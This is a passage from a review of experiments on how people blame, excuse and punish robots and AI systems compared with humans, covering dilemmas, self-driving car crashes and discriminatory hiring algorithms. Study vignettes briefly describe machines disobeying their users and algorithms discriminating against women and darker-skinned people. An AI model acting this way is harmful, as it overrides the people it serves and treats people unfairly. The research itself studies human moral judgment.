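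Comparing Japanese and American participants also tests whether people withhold the excuse from robots because they cannot imagine a robot being torn, though the researchers did not design the comparison for this purpose. Japanese participants rated robots' capacity for feelings higher than Americans did (3.45 against 2.17 on a ten-point scale), so if that explanation were right, they should have been readier to excuse the robot. Instead, their asymmetry for inaction was if anything larger (*d* = 0.42 against 0.24).

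In the missile strike case, the human got *more* blame for holding back. The chain of command is a sensible explanation, but it makes the theory more flexible than is ideal. If imagining a human's situation sometimes lowers blame for refusing and sometimes raises it, the theory has to predict which will happen before the results come in. It seems well supported that people apply different excuses to humans and machines. It is plausible that they do so by imagining the human's conflict, but the evidence for this is mixed so far.

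### Results from other laboratories

Zhang and colleagues tested similar questions at Wuhan University in China and found a simpler pattern. In the first experiment of *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), 195 students read the classic trolley dilemma with either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" at the switch. They blamed the AI more than the worker (44.0 against 31.6), whatever it decided. There was no sign that the decision affected blame, or that it affected blame more for one agent than for the other.

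An interaction is hard to detect in a sample this size, so this result may not contradict the mine train studies. If the true asymmetry were the American average of 0.25, an experiment with 195 people would detect it only about four times in ten. The overall difference is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues analyzed all the students, including any who thought it absurd to blame a program, and such students would have lowered the AI's average.

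A second experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push somebody off a bridge into its path. The 194 students blamed the agent more for pushing (53.2) than for standing back (38.1), and whether the agent was a human or an AI made no difference. This matches what Scheutz and Malle found when they made the single miner's death the means of saving the four. Zhang and colleagues think that a violent act provokes an emotional reaction that leaves people paying little attention to who committed it, whereas the switch dilemma gives them time to reflect that a machine should not be making such decisions. They did not measure emotion or attention, and they call this interpretation speculation.

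In a third experiment, 236 other students judged both dilemmas. They rated the AI's conduct at the switch less permissible than the human's (50.0 against 58.6), a difference not found in the first experiment. The earlier difference in blame did not clearly reappear. The test of whether the type of agent affected blame more in one dilemma than in the other gave *p* = 0.061.

A general dislike of machines making moral decisions would explain the first experiment but little of the other evidence. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* points out that such a dislike should apply to every decision a machine makes, but people object only to some. They accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force and reject the same decision from a machine. Yet they allow both a human nurse and a robot nurse to disobey orders that would violate a patient's autonomy.

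In the mine train dilemma, the utilitarian choice is also the one that requires action, so people who blame a robot for standing by may be blaming it for not saving the most lives or simply for doing nothing. The rescue dilemmas separate these two explanations by removing the option of doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with such dilemmas, involving 3,752 people in total. A rescuer can save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who caused it. In the maritime version, those two were drunk.

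People judged the robot's decision more favorably when it saved the one innocent person, although a strictly utilitarian robot would save the two who were at fault. A web survey of about 19,000 people showed the same preference. People judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. The preference for the robot reversed when all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, which suggests that people want a robot to save the greater number only when nobody has a better claim to rescue. Judgments of the human and the robot differed most when the decision broke a norm. *Innocence over utilitarianism* concludes that people do not always expect robots to be utilitarian.

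This fits the idea of mitigation better than the original idea of a utilitarian robot. The human lifeguard, unlike the robot, can depart from the preferred choice without being blamed more for it. The repairman who leaves the switch alone seems to have the same latitude, at least among people who think flipping it was acceptable, but the pilot who cancels the strike does not.

The latitude also doesn't appear in every study where machines and people break the same norm. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people. In the first two, participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that followed it, and the difference was equally large for humans and machines. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human moral standards when they see them as acting autonomously. In the strike study, by contrast, stressing the drone's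 independence went with a larger difference from the human. Some readers may take "autonomous" to mean unsupervised, while others may take it to mean removed from human obligations.

Even the finding that people apply similar norms to humans and machines may not extend far beyond trolley and missile dilemmas. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) studied choices in which fairness conflicts with welfare, and reported what they call a value fork, in which people's view of the right choice depends on whether a human or an AI is making it. If people apply different norms to the two, a human and an AI that make the same decision have not committed the same violation, so unequal blame is not evidence that people excuse one more readily than the other.

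## Perceived mind as a cause of blame, from 2018

The 2007 survey of mind perception found only a correlation between agency and punishment. Some researchers have since varied how much of a mind a machine seems to have, but researchers have more often measured perceived mind and moral judgment in the same people and tested whether the two are correlated.

### Who may decide

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) used nine online studies to test whether people want machines to make life-and-death decisions. In one story, a car hits a child, who will probably be paralyzed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate, and the child dies. On a scale from 1 to 5, people found it more acceptable for the doctor to make the decision (2.81) than for the computer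 (1.91). They still preferred the doctor when the operation succeeded (3.43 against 2.71), so an expectation that the computer would decide badly does not fully explain the preference. Stories about driving, parole and missile strikes gave similar results.

Participants also rated the decision-maker's mind. When Jason died, HealthComp scored 2.31 for agency and 1.12 for experience, while Dr. Jones scored 4.10 and 3.96. Bigman and Gray then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups is explained by a third measure, here perceived mind. The table converts their results into points on the five-point scale. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

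| Decision | Human's lead over machine | Through agency | Through experience | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, child dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| Missile strike, children die | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Same strike, reworded | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Missile strike, good or bad outcome | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

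Perceived mind accounts for more than half of the difference in every row, but the split between agency and experience varies widely. Agency accounts for about four times as much as experience in the parole study, and the ratio is reversed in the first missile study. In the last row, the part attributed to experience is not statistically significant. The split is unstable partly because nearly everyone rates a computer's experience close to the bottom of the scale. A participant's experience rating therefore almost reveals whether they read about a human or a machine, which makes it hard for the analysis to separate the effect of perceived experience from that of the human or machine label. In three of the studies, participants also read that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but the reworded missile story left this out and participants still preferred the human.

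A mediation analysis also cannot show that people judge a machine's mind before they decide whether to permit its use. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding on parole may rate it low on everything, including its ability to think. The studies also measured permission rather than blame, and the two may not change in the same direction. A doctor's ability to think ahead makes people more willing to let the doctor decide, but it also gives them grounds to blame the doctor for a bad decision.

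One of the nine studies did vary how much mind the machine seemed to have. 240 people heard HealthComp speak, either in a flat voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive voice, saying it did. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability hardly changed (2.29 against 2.43, *p* = 0.32). Bigman and Gray suggest that the added mind made the computer more acceptable while its eeriness made it less so, and that the two effects canceled out. That explanation assumes that perceived mind makes a machine more acceptable, which the study was meant to test. The voice may simply have made no difference to acceptability. However, 1.95 is still far below the rating people gave the doctor, so they might respond differently to a machine they really believed could feel.

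Competence had a clearer effect, but only when people could compare the doctor with the computer. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Among people who read about only one of the two, a higher success rate did not make the decision more acceptable.

### More agency or more feeling

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, separately varied agency, the ability to plan and act, and experience, the ability to feel. They analyzed answers from 625 people in Britain, each of whom read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The machines were described as having both abilities, only one, or neither. Participants then judged Alice's conduct in nine incidents. In one, Alice digs through a grave with an excavator without noticing. In another, Alice sets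 salaries and consistently gives women smaller raises.

For each incident, participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was. Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how wrongness (*W*) depends on perceived harm (*H*) and perceived intent (*I*), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns below show the wrongness their equations predict for the most harmful possible action, first with no perceived intent and then with full perceived intent.

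| Alice is | Equation | Accident | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI* | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| A high-agency machine | *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI* | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| A low-agency machine | *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I* | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged the low-agency machine more harshly than the human for a severe accident and more leniently for deliberate harm. When the machine had more agency, people judged it much as they judged the human in both cases. Averaged over all levels of harm and intent, the difference between the human's equation and the machine's fell from 0.068 to 0.030. The descriptions of Alice's feelings had no consistent effect.

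Agency made accidental harm seem less wrong and deliberate harm seem more wrong, which is also how people judge harm by other humans.

The finding about intent is fragile. Zhang and colleagues simplified their equations by dropping every term that was not significant in both versions of their analysis. In one dropped term, agency reduced the weight people give to intent, and this term was significant in the version that adjusts for differences between individual raters. When that term is restored, agency no longer increases the weight of intent at a typical level of harm; its effect is about zero in one version and negative in the other. The finding about harm is more robust. In both versions, people judging a high-agency machine relied less on the amount of damage, at least when they saw little intent.

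Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked about blame, which Zhang and colleagues had not. They wrote 24 stories about accidents, none of which describes the machine as choosing anything. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod that a machine is moving along the line goes through the worker's shoulder. They called the machine either "an autonomous robot" or just "a machine". In two studies, with 145 and 143 people, each person read eight stories, four with each label.

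The robot label raised perceived agency by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and blame by 0.29 points in the first study and 0.35 in the second. These effects are small. Perceived experience, measured only in the second study, was near the bottom of the scale for both labels, so it cannot explain the extra blame. The blame score included a question about whether the machine caused the accident, so calling a machine autonomous may have raised the score by making it seem more like the cause, as well as more deserving of criticism.

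Dawtry and Callan's third study is the most direct test of whether perceived agency leads to blame. It gave 282 people a description of an armed humanoid robot with either more or less advanced sensors, target tracking and independence from human oversight. Participants rated the robot's agency before reading about a raid in which it fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances and a girl later died. They rated the more advanced robot higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95, *d* = 0.33).

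Changing the robot's description raised perceived agency by 1.09 points and blame by 0.58 points, or about 0.53 points of blame per point of agency. The first two studies, which compared people's ratings, gave similar figures of 0.57 and 0.54. If the earlier correlation existed only because some people rate robots high or low on everything, changing the description should not have reproduced it.

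However, the description changed the robot's abilities as well as how much of a mind it seemed to have. A robot with better sensors is more likely to be able to tell a girl from a gunman. In the Path Model of Blame, that greater capacity to prevent the harm is a reason for more blame, even if the observer doesn't think about the robot's mind. So the study supports a causal role for agency in the broad sense, which includes perception and control, but not necessarily for what people ordinarily call a mind.

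The two sets of experiments also seem to conflict over accidents. More agency made a machine's action seem less wrong in Zhang and colleagues' study but made the machine seem more blameworthy in Dawtry and Callan's. This may be because one study asked about wrongness and the other about blame. Cushman found that people can see little wrong in an accident and still assign some blame for it. A capable machine's accident may look more like an honest mistake, and also more like something the machine should have avoided. Testing this would require asking people both questions about the same accidents.

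### When the cause is unclear

In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai, Miyake and colleagues designed a game in which it was hard to say who was at fault. Participants in Japan played ten rounds with each of three partners: a woman they believed was another participant, a small robot that nodded and greeted them, and a computer with a webcam.

In each round, both players chose whether to ask for more money or leave it to the other. If only one asked, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, each lost 10 yen, and if neither did, nobody got anything. Participants were falsely told that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. The partner's choices were random, with six requests for more money in every ten rounds, so someone who asked for more every time would have earned only 340 yen. Participants then rated how responsible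 they and their partner were for the disappointing result.

With the robot, people who saw more agency held it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43), and people who saw more experience held it more responsible (0.34). Kawai and colleagues suggest that people treated agency as skill in the game. A skilled robot seemed unlikely to have caused the failure, so they looked for the cause in their own choices. People may have held a robot with emotions more responsible because they thought it was acting selfishly.

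Kawai and colleagues conclude that the role of perceived mind depends on the partner, because neither correlation was significant for the computer. But that conclusion is weakly supported, since the analysis included only 48 people. The computer's correlations (−0.23 and 0.28) had the same signs as the robot's, and chance could easily explain the differences between them. With the human partner, people who came to see her as having less agency during the game were more likely to see her as the cause, which also fits the idea that agency meant skill.

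The Path Model offers one possible way to reconcile this result with Dawtry and Callan's accidents. In the model, observers first ask who caused the harm, and at that step a machine's apparent competence can make them less likely to suspect it. Once they are sure the machine did it, the same competence suggests that it could have done better. Perceived agency could therefore lower blame when the cause is unclear and raise it when the cause is clear. The two studies differ in many other respects, however, including whether the person judging had lost any money.

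### What makes a machine seem to have a mind

Factors other than descriptions and labels also affect how people see a machine. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36 studies to identify what leads people to see machines as moral agents. The factors they list include the machine's human-like behavior and appearance, how it is presented, the observer's age and culture, and the setting, such as the military or other high-stakes situations. They conclude that people grant machines "partial" moral agency.

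The review cannot establish that perceived moral agency causes blame. A direct measure of perceived moral agency was developed only recently and few studies have used it, so Tok and colleagues also count other responses, including blame, as signs of it. When blame is itself counted as a sign of perceived moral agency, the two will tend to appear together whether or not one causes the other.

Changing a robot's appearance to make it seem to have more of a mind changes other things too. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, studied the unease people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human. They showed moral dilemmas to 150 people in a Finnish public library and 398 people online. A picture beside each dilemma showed who made the decision: an ordinary man, Honda's white humanoid robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or a blend of Sonny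 and a human face. People rated the same decisions as less moral when Sonny or the blend made them than when the man or Asimo did.

When the researchers tested the pictures for perceived agency, the three robots scored about the same (4.32 for Asimo, 4.61 for Sonny and 4.33 for the blend, out of 7). So the two eerie faces lowered people's opinion of a decision without much changing how capable the robot seemed of making one. The faces may have changed perceived experience, or people may have disliked them. Laakasuo and colleagues think people may struggle with something that is neither clearly a robot nor clearly a human.

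As in the Bigman and Gray studies, the ratings did not measure blame. They still suggest that perceived mind may not explain the whole difference between judgments of a humanlike robot and a mechanical one. The same caution applies to Malle and Scheutz's drawings of mine robots, where a humanoid body seemed to bring judgments closer to those of a human.

### Harm first, mind second

Perceived mind and blame could also be linked because harm makes people look for a mind. In Alicke's model, people who react badly to an event exaggerate the agent's control over it, and they might exaggerate its mind in the same way. Dawtry and Callan did not test this. They argue that earlier research shows that perceived mental states affect blame, and that people have no reason to blame a robot more than a machine for an identical accident unless the robot first seems to have more agency. The second argument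 is weak, since people could blame the robot more simply because they dislike robots. Their third study is better evidence than either argument, because participants rated the robot's agency before they knew that anybody would get hurt.

In one of their missile studies, Bigman and Gray randomly varied the outcome. The missile either missed the terrorist and killed four children on their way to school, or killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. People saw less mind after the bad outcome (2.56) than after the good one (2.89), which is the opposite of what the reverse path predicts. But each average combines ratings of a human officer and a computer, and ratings of both agency and experience. A botched strike may also make anyone look worse at planning, which was one of the abilities people rated.

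Kawai and colleagues had participants rate their partner's mind both before and after the game. Average ratings hardly changed, so losing money did not in general lead people to see more of a mind in the robot or the computer. Mind ratings from before the game were not significantly related to responsibility ratings for any partner, but for the robot, mind ratings from after the game were. The data fit two explanations. People may have learned something about the robot by playing with it, or they may have decided whose fault the result was and adjusted their view of the robot to match.

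Surprise could affect how much agency people see in a robot more than harm does. Dawtry and Callan cite research in which people saw more agency in robots that behaved unpredictably, presumably because attributing a mind to a robot helps people make sense of its strange behavior. An accident is usually unexpected, so it might raise perceived agency even if nobody got hurt. An experiment could test this by comparing harmful accidents with equally surprising harmless ones.

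### Punishment as a separate test

It is even less clear what it means to punish a machine than to blame one, since a machine that feels nothing cannot suffer. Perceived experience might therefore matter more for punishment than for blame. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) tested this in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, using a small humanoid robot called Nao. The robot told participants the mine train story as its own experience and admitted that it had left the switch alone, so four miners died. It told half the participants this matter-of-factly. With the rest, it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed.

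Two of the studies used videos, with 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and a third put 106 people in a Dutch laboratory with the robot itself. In all three, participants saw the remorseful robot as having more feelings and more agency than the unemotional one (agency was rated about 5.0 out of 7, against 3.8 to 4.0). Because the show of remorse raised both ratings, it can't be used to separate the effect of perceived feelings from that of perceived agency.

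The paper's title is misleading about how much people wanted to punish the robot. On a scale from 1 to 7, blame for the deaths averaged 3.13 among the Americans and 2.59 among the Dutch participants online, while punishment averaged only 2.64 and 2.18. The title refers to the finding that, in the two online studies, perceived mind significantly predicted how much punishment people wanted but not how much they blamed the robot. Among the Americans, though, the result for blame was close to significant (*p* = 0.07), and the fact that only one result reached significance does not show that perceived mind relates differently to blame and punishment. In the laboratory, perceived mind predicted neither blame nor punishment.

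Most of Lee and colleagues' results link seeing more feeling in a robot to wanting more punishment for it, although they conclude that people may punish a robot because it seems to lack feelings. In an additional analysis of the American data that accounted for what participants would have done at the switch, people who saw more feeling in the robot wanted more punishment, and people who saw more agency wanted less. Kawai and colleagues found the same pattern for responsibility. In the Dutch online study, perceived feeling also went with more punishment, except when the robot scored high on agency (above about 5.4 out of 7). These analyses use the mind that people reported seeing, not the version of the robot they were randomly given, so the results are correlational despite the experimental design.

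Other factors may have influenced these ratings as much as perceived mind did. Americans who would have flipped the switch themselves blamed the robot more than those who would not have (3.01 versus 2.18). In the laboratory, people whose disgust or anger rose during the encounter wanted more punishment (correlations of 0.40 and 0.35) and assigned more blame. Lee and colleagues suspect that the laboratory results differed from the online ones because the laboratory participants had met the experimenters and felt less anonymous. They may be right, but the online results were weak enough that the failure to repeat them needs no special explanation.

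Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, found that people are less inclined to punish an algorithm for discrimination than a human, and traced this to the belief that algorithms lack free will. People wanted to punish the algorithm more if it was more human-like or if they tended to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Free will is closer to agency than to experience, so these results fit the 2007 survey better than they fit the idea that people punish a machine for its feelings or its lack of them.

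## Accidents and wrongdoing by machines and by people, from 2018

Most complaints about real machines concern plain failures, such as a car that hits someone or a hiring program that rejects women, rather than choices between two bad options like those in the mine and missile stories. In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) took seven such failures from the news. In one, an AI system judged a beauty contest and picked mostly light-skinned winners, and the media called it racist. They varied whether people read about the bad outcome and whether they read about the AI's algorithm.

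Both pieces of information made people more likely to report a moral violation, but only 43.5% of those who read about the bad outcome were sure that one had occurred. In the Path Model, people blame only after they notice a broken norm. An average blame rating for a biased program therefore combines answers from people who think it did something wrong with answers from people who doubt that a moral violation occurred.

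The bad outcome made people attribute more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organization, the programmer or the users. This is surprising if people regard a program as a tool, since a tool's failure should reflect on whoever built or used it. People who saw more of a mind in the AI also rated it as more intentional and more in the wrong, but this is only a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

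### Crashes with one driver and with two

In March 2018, an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian, the first such death. The car failed to brake when it should have, and the backup driver braked too late. Press coverage focused on the distracted driver. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies to test whether people generally focus on the driver in such cases, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

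Most of the stories involve a car with two drivers, each of which can be a human or a machine. The first steers, while the second watches and can override the first. In some stories, the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into a pedestrian, so only the second makes a mistake. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does nothing, so both make a mistake. In the main studies, people rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. They also combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company behind it.

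In the first two studies, when only one driver made a mistake, that driver received about 60 points more blame than the other, and whether that driver was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, the human received about 17 points more blame than the machine. In the second study, the machine received 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone, 59.5 when it drove with a human watching, and 48.5 when it watched a human drive.

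Awad and colleagues conclude that having a human in the loop reduces the blame the machine gets. Their first study also included a car in which machines filled both roles. The machine in that car got 68 points of blame, compared with 57.2 and 53.4 when it shared control with a human. But a machine that fills both roles makes both mistakes, so some of the extra blame may be for the second one.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the stories looked like newspaper articles, 375 people gave the human 10.7 points more than the machine, but a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans gave the human only 2.6 points more. That sample gave the machine about 66 points and the human between 68 and 69. Awad and colleagues warn that juries will treat car makers too leniently after such crashes, and suggest that federal law may have to set the safety standards. But a jury resembles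 the representative sample more than the earlier samples, and a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning. They also note that 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more, but this count adds little evidence because each participant belongs to several of the groups.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies, with 198 and 317 people, in which the car had only one driver. Each person read five or six stories in which the driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was always human for some people and always a machine for others. The situations were simple, complex or (in the second study only) novel. In a novel situation, the driver might have to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

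People blamed the machine more than the human in both studies, with a *d* of roughly 0.25 to 0.35. In the second study, the difference was clear for complex and novel situations but inconclusive for simple ones. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame averaged 73 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

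| | Awad and colleagues | Franklin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | A human and a machine share control | A human or a machine drives alone |
| Who makes a mistake | Both, in the stories where blame differed | The only driver |
| What each person rates | Both drivers in the same crash | One kind of driver |
| Who gets more blame | The human | The machine |
| Size of the difference | About 17 points in the first two studies, 2.6 in the representative sample | *d* of about 0.25 to 0.35 |

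Both results can be true because the blame a machine gets depends on whether it shares the car with a human. In Awad and colleagues' second study, a machine driving alone got about 76 points of blame. In a shared car, the machine got 49 to 60 and the human got roughly 68 to 75, according to the paper's regression for the human. So a machine may get more blame than a human when each drives alone, but less when both make a mistake in a shared car.

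It is harder to explain why people blame the human more in a shared car. They did so whether the human was driving or monitoring the machine, and a machine that monitored got less blame than one that drove. Failing to catch the other's mistake therefore does not seem to explain the result. Bonnefon and colleagues, who all worked on the shared-control study, write in their review that the reason for the reversal is not yet clear and that most of the evidence comes from driving.

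People may also overestimate what a human driver can do. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* that drivers can't reasonably be expected to stay alert and take over the moment the automation fails. In the Path Model, a driver who couldn't have prevented a crash should get little blame. People who blame such a driver have either misjudged the driver's capacity or not considered it.

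The extra blame on the human may also be limited to cases in which one driver supervises the other. In Meier and colleagues' stories about driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. An experiment that varied only whether one agent supervised the other could test whether supervision explains why these results differ from Awad and colleagues'.

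### Why a lone machine gets more blame

The evidence doesn't support the idea that people blame a machine more for a crash because they think it drives better than a human and should have avoided it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of the shared-control paper, reports that people rated human and machine drivers as equally competent. Franklin and colleagues' participants expected a mistake slightly more from the machine (5.35 against 5.02) and rated the same situations as more difficult when a machine was driving. Under the Path Model, both beliefs should have reduced the blame they gave the machine.

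Franklin and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to a higher standard, whatever they think of their abilities. The standard would concern what a machine should do rather than what it can do, so a car that can't handle a difficult road perhaps shouldn't be on it. A representative survey of American drivers, reported by Bonnefon and colleagues, supports the idea. The median driver claimed to be in the top quarter of drivers and thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the same people wanted self-driving cars to be far safer still. But Franklin and colleagues did not measure what standard their participants applied. Their closest evidence is that people who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

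People may also blame machines more partly because they fill gaps in the story differently for machines than for humans. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found that 2,647 participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when the details of the accident were unspecified. The driver's intent and effort to prevent the crash were crucial to blame. Readers told only that a driver hit somebody may imagine a person slamming on the brakes, but may not imagine a machine trying to do anything.

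### Outcomes and intentions

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, extended the comparison far beyond driving. They used dozens of stories and randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about either a human or a machine. In four of the stories, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or a dog, either because the victim runs into the road or because the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree. People judged the human driver more favorably than the driverless car, even though neither made an obvious mistake. These were lone drivers, so the result fits Franklin and colleagues' findings.

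In another story, a tsunami approaches a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the evacuation failed, people judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician. When the decision-maker chose the safe option, people judged the two almost the same.

In some stories, people judged the human more harshly than the machine. They thought it was worse for a cleaner to wipe a bathroom floor with an old national flag than for a robot to do so. The same was true of several stories about discrimination, such as one about a college recruiter biased against African American applicants. When a recruiter or manager corrected an earlier bias, people tended to be more willing to promote a human than an algorithm in that role.

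Hidalgo and colleagues summarize the pattern by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes a model in which how wrong a machine's action seems depends almost entirely on how harmful people think it was. For a human, what matters is perceived harm multiplied by perceived intention. If both run from 0 to 1, a human action with a harm of 0.9 scores 0.09 when intention is 0.1 and 0.81 when intention is 0.9. The machine's score depends on the 0.9 for harm in both cases. Under this model, people would be harder on machines after accidents and harder on humans after apparently deliberate wrongs.

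The model explains the difference between the crash and discrimination stories well, but "outcome" is a misleading word for what it uses, because harm and intention are both participants' ratings and may partly reflect what people already thought of the agent. In the failed evacuation, the same number of people died in both versions, yet people rated the algorithm's action as more harmful. They also rated the two decisions as equally intentional, so the difference in intention that the model relies on was missing. When the evacuation succeeded and everyone lived, people still preferred the politician. If they judged machines purely by outcomes, they should have rated the algorithm more favorably.

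Later work from the same group makes the contrast less sharp. In the British study of Alice, perceived intention affected judgments of machines too. Hidalgo and colleagues also repeated the original mine train experiment with 200 people and found only a weak asymmetry, which was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

### Discrimination by an algorithm

If people excuse machines because they see no bad intention in them, the effect should be clear in cases of discrimination, since prejudice is a motive. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the main story, based on a real Amazon hiring program, a technology company hires almost no women as software engineers. An audit finds that a human resources specialist, or in the other version a self-learning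 algorithm, gave women's applications lower ratings.

Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the human did (*d* = 0.42). People also rated the algorithm as less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The effect was not significant among the first 240 participants (*p* = 0.098), so the researchers registered a plan to add more and brought the total to about 800. Adding participants after looking at a result makes a false positive more likely, but five further studies found the same effect, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain (*d* = 0.26). The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than in the main study.

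This difference does not seem to come from ignorance about algorithms either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between the algorithm and the human.

Two of the studies tried to change the apparent motive directly, with conflicting results. In one, people read that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women either badly or well. When the company was sexist, people saw more prejudice in the algorithm and were about as outraged as when a human had discriminated (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7). Outrage was lower, at 4.96, when the company was egalitarian. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may simply have been angry at the programmers.

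The other study never mentioned the programmers. It described the algorithm either as a mathematical tool or as something like a person, with its own tastes and opinions. The second description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 but left outrage unchanged at 52. Bigman and colleagues think an unknown second effect canceled out the increase in outrage that greater perceived prejudice would have caused. The result could equally mean that perceived prejudice contributes less to outrage than the earlier correlations suggested.

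The company that uses the algorithm may benefit from the weaker reaction. In the final study, people were less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. In another study, where each person judged both kinds of company, the company with the algorithm scored 54 on a combined measure of blame, punishment and anger, and the company with the human scored 60. The company also got less praise when its algorithm favored women.

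Outrage at the company followed a different pattern. Before people learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human (24 against 11). Learning about the discrimination then raised outrage by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human, and the final levels, 65 and 60, did not differ significantly. So a company can end up no better off even when its algorithm's discrimination adds less outrage, because people also object to the use of an algorithm. Whether the algorithm protects the company may depend on whether people judge only the discrimination or also the decision to automate.

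### Equally wrong but less blameworthy

Outrage, wrongness and blame can vary separately. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, measured wrongness and blame for the same acts. They wrote 18 short scenes in which a machine does something wrong, and matched them with scenes in which a human does nearly the same thing. For example, a referee makes bad calls to help a favored team, a trainer jabs a dog to make it do tricks, and a mascot boos its own school's team. In the second of their studies, 281 people each read six scenes about either humans or machines.

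On a five-point scale, people rated the acts almost equally wrong whether machines or humans committed them (averages of 3.41 and 3.56), but they blamed the machines far less (2.34 against 3.88). The reported tests correspond to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.1 for wrongness and about 1.1 for blame.

Most of the difference in blame disappeared once Maninger and Shank adjusted for the components of the Path Model, including perceived intent and ability to change the outcome. People called 44% of the machines' acts intentional, compared with 82% of the humans', and thought the machines had much less ability to change the outcome (2.01 against 3.60 on a four-point scale). However, each person gave all these ratings together, so the result also fits Alicke's model.

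Maninger and Shank conclude that machines that directly harm someone get about as much blame as humans do. This is true only after the same adjustment. Before it, machines got less blame across all six types of violation. The examples of harm were also mild. Besides the dog trainer, they included a weight-loss kiosk that tells a woman she looks fat in her jeans and a website that labels her photo an overweight bulldog. The study does not show how people would judge a machine that had killed someone.

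In one scene about disobedience, a robot turned its back on a user who was questioning its work. In another, a smart home system turned up the television while its user was talking. People saw nothing wrong with such disobedience in 39% of the ratings for machines, compared with 18% of those for humans. This difference fits the explanation for the missile study's results, that a pilot, unlike a drone, belongs to a chain of command.

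### How much a pooled estimate can say

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to a machine and to a human who performed equally well. Their meta-analysis combined 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies, covering 23 kinds of response, including trust, liking and task performance. Only 18 of the effect sizes, from 12 studies, concern responsibility.

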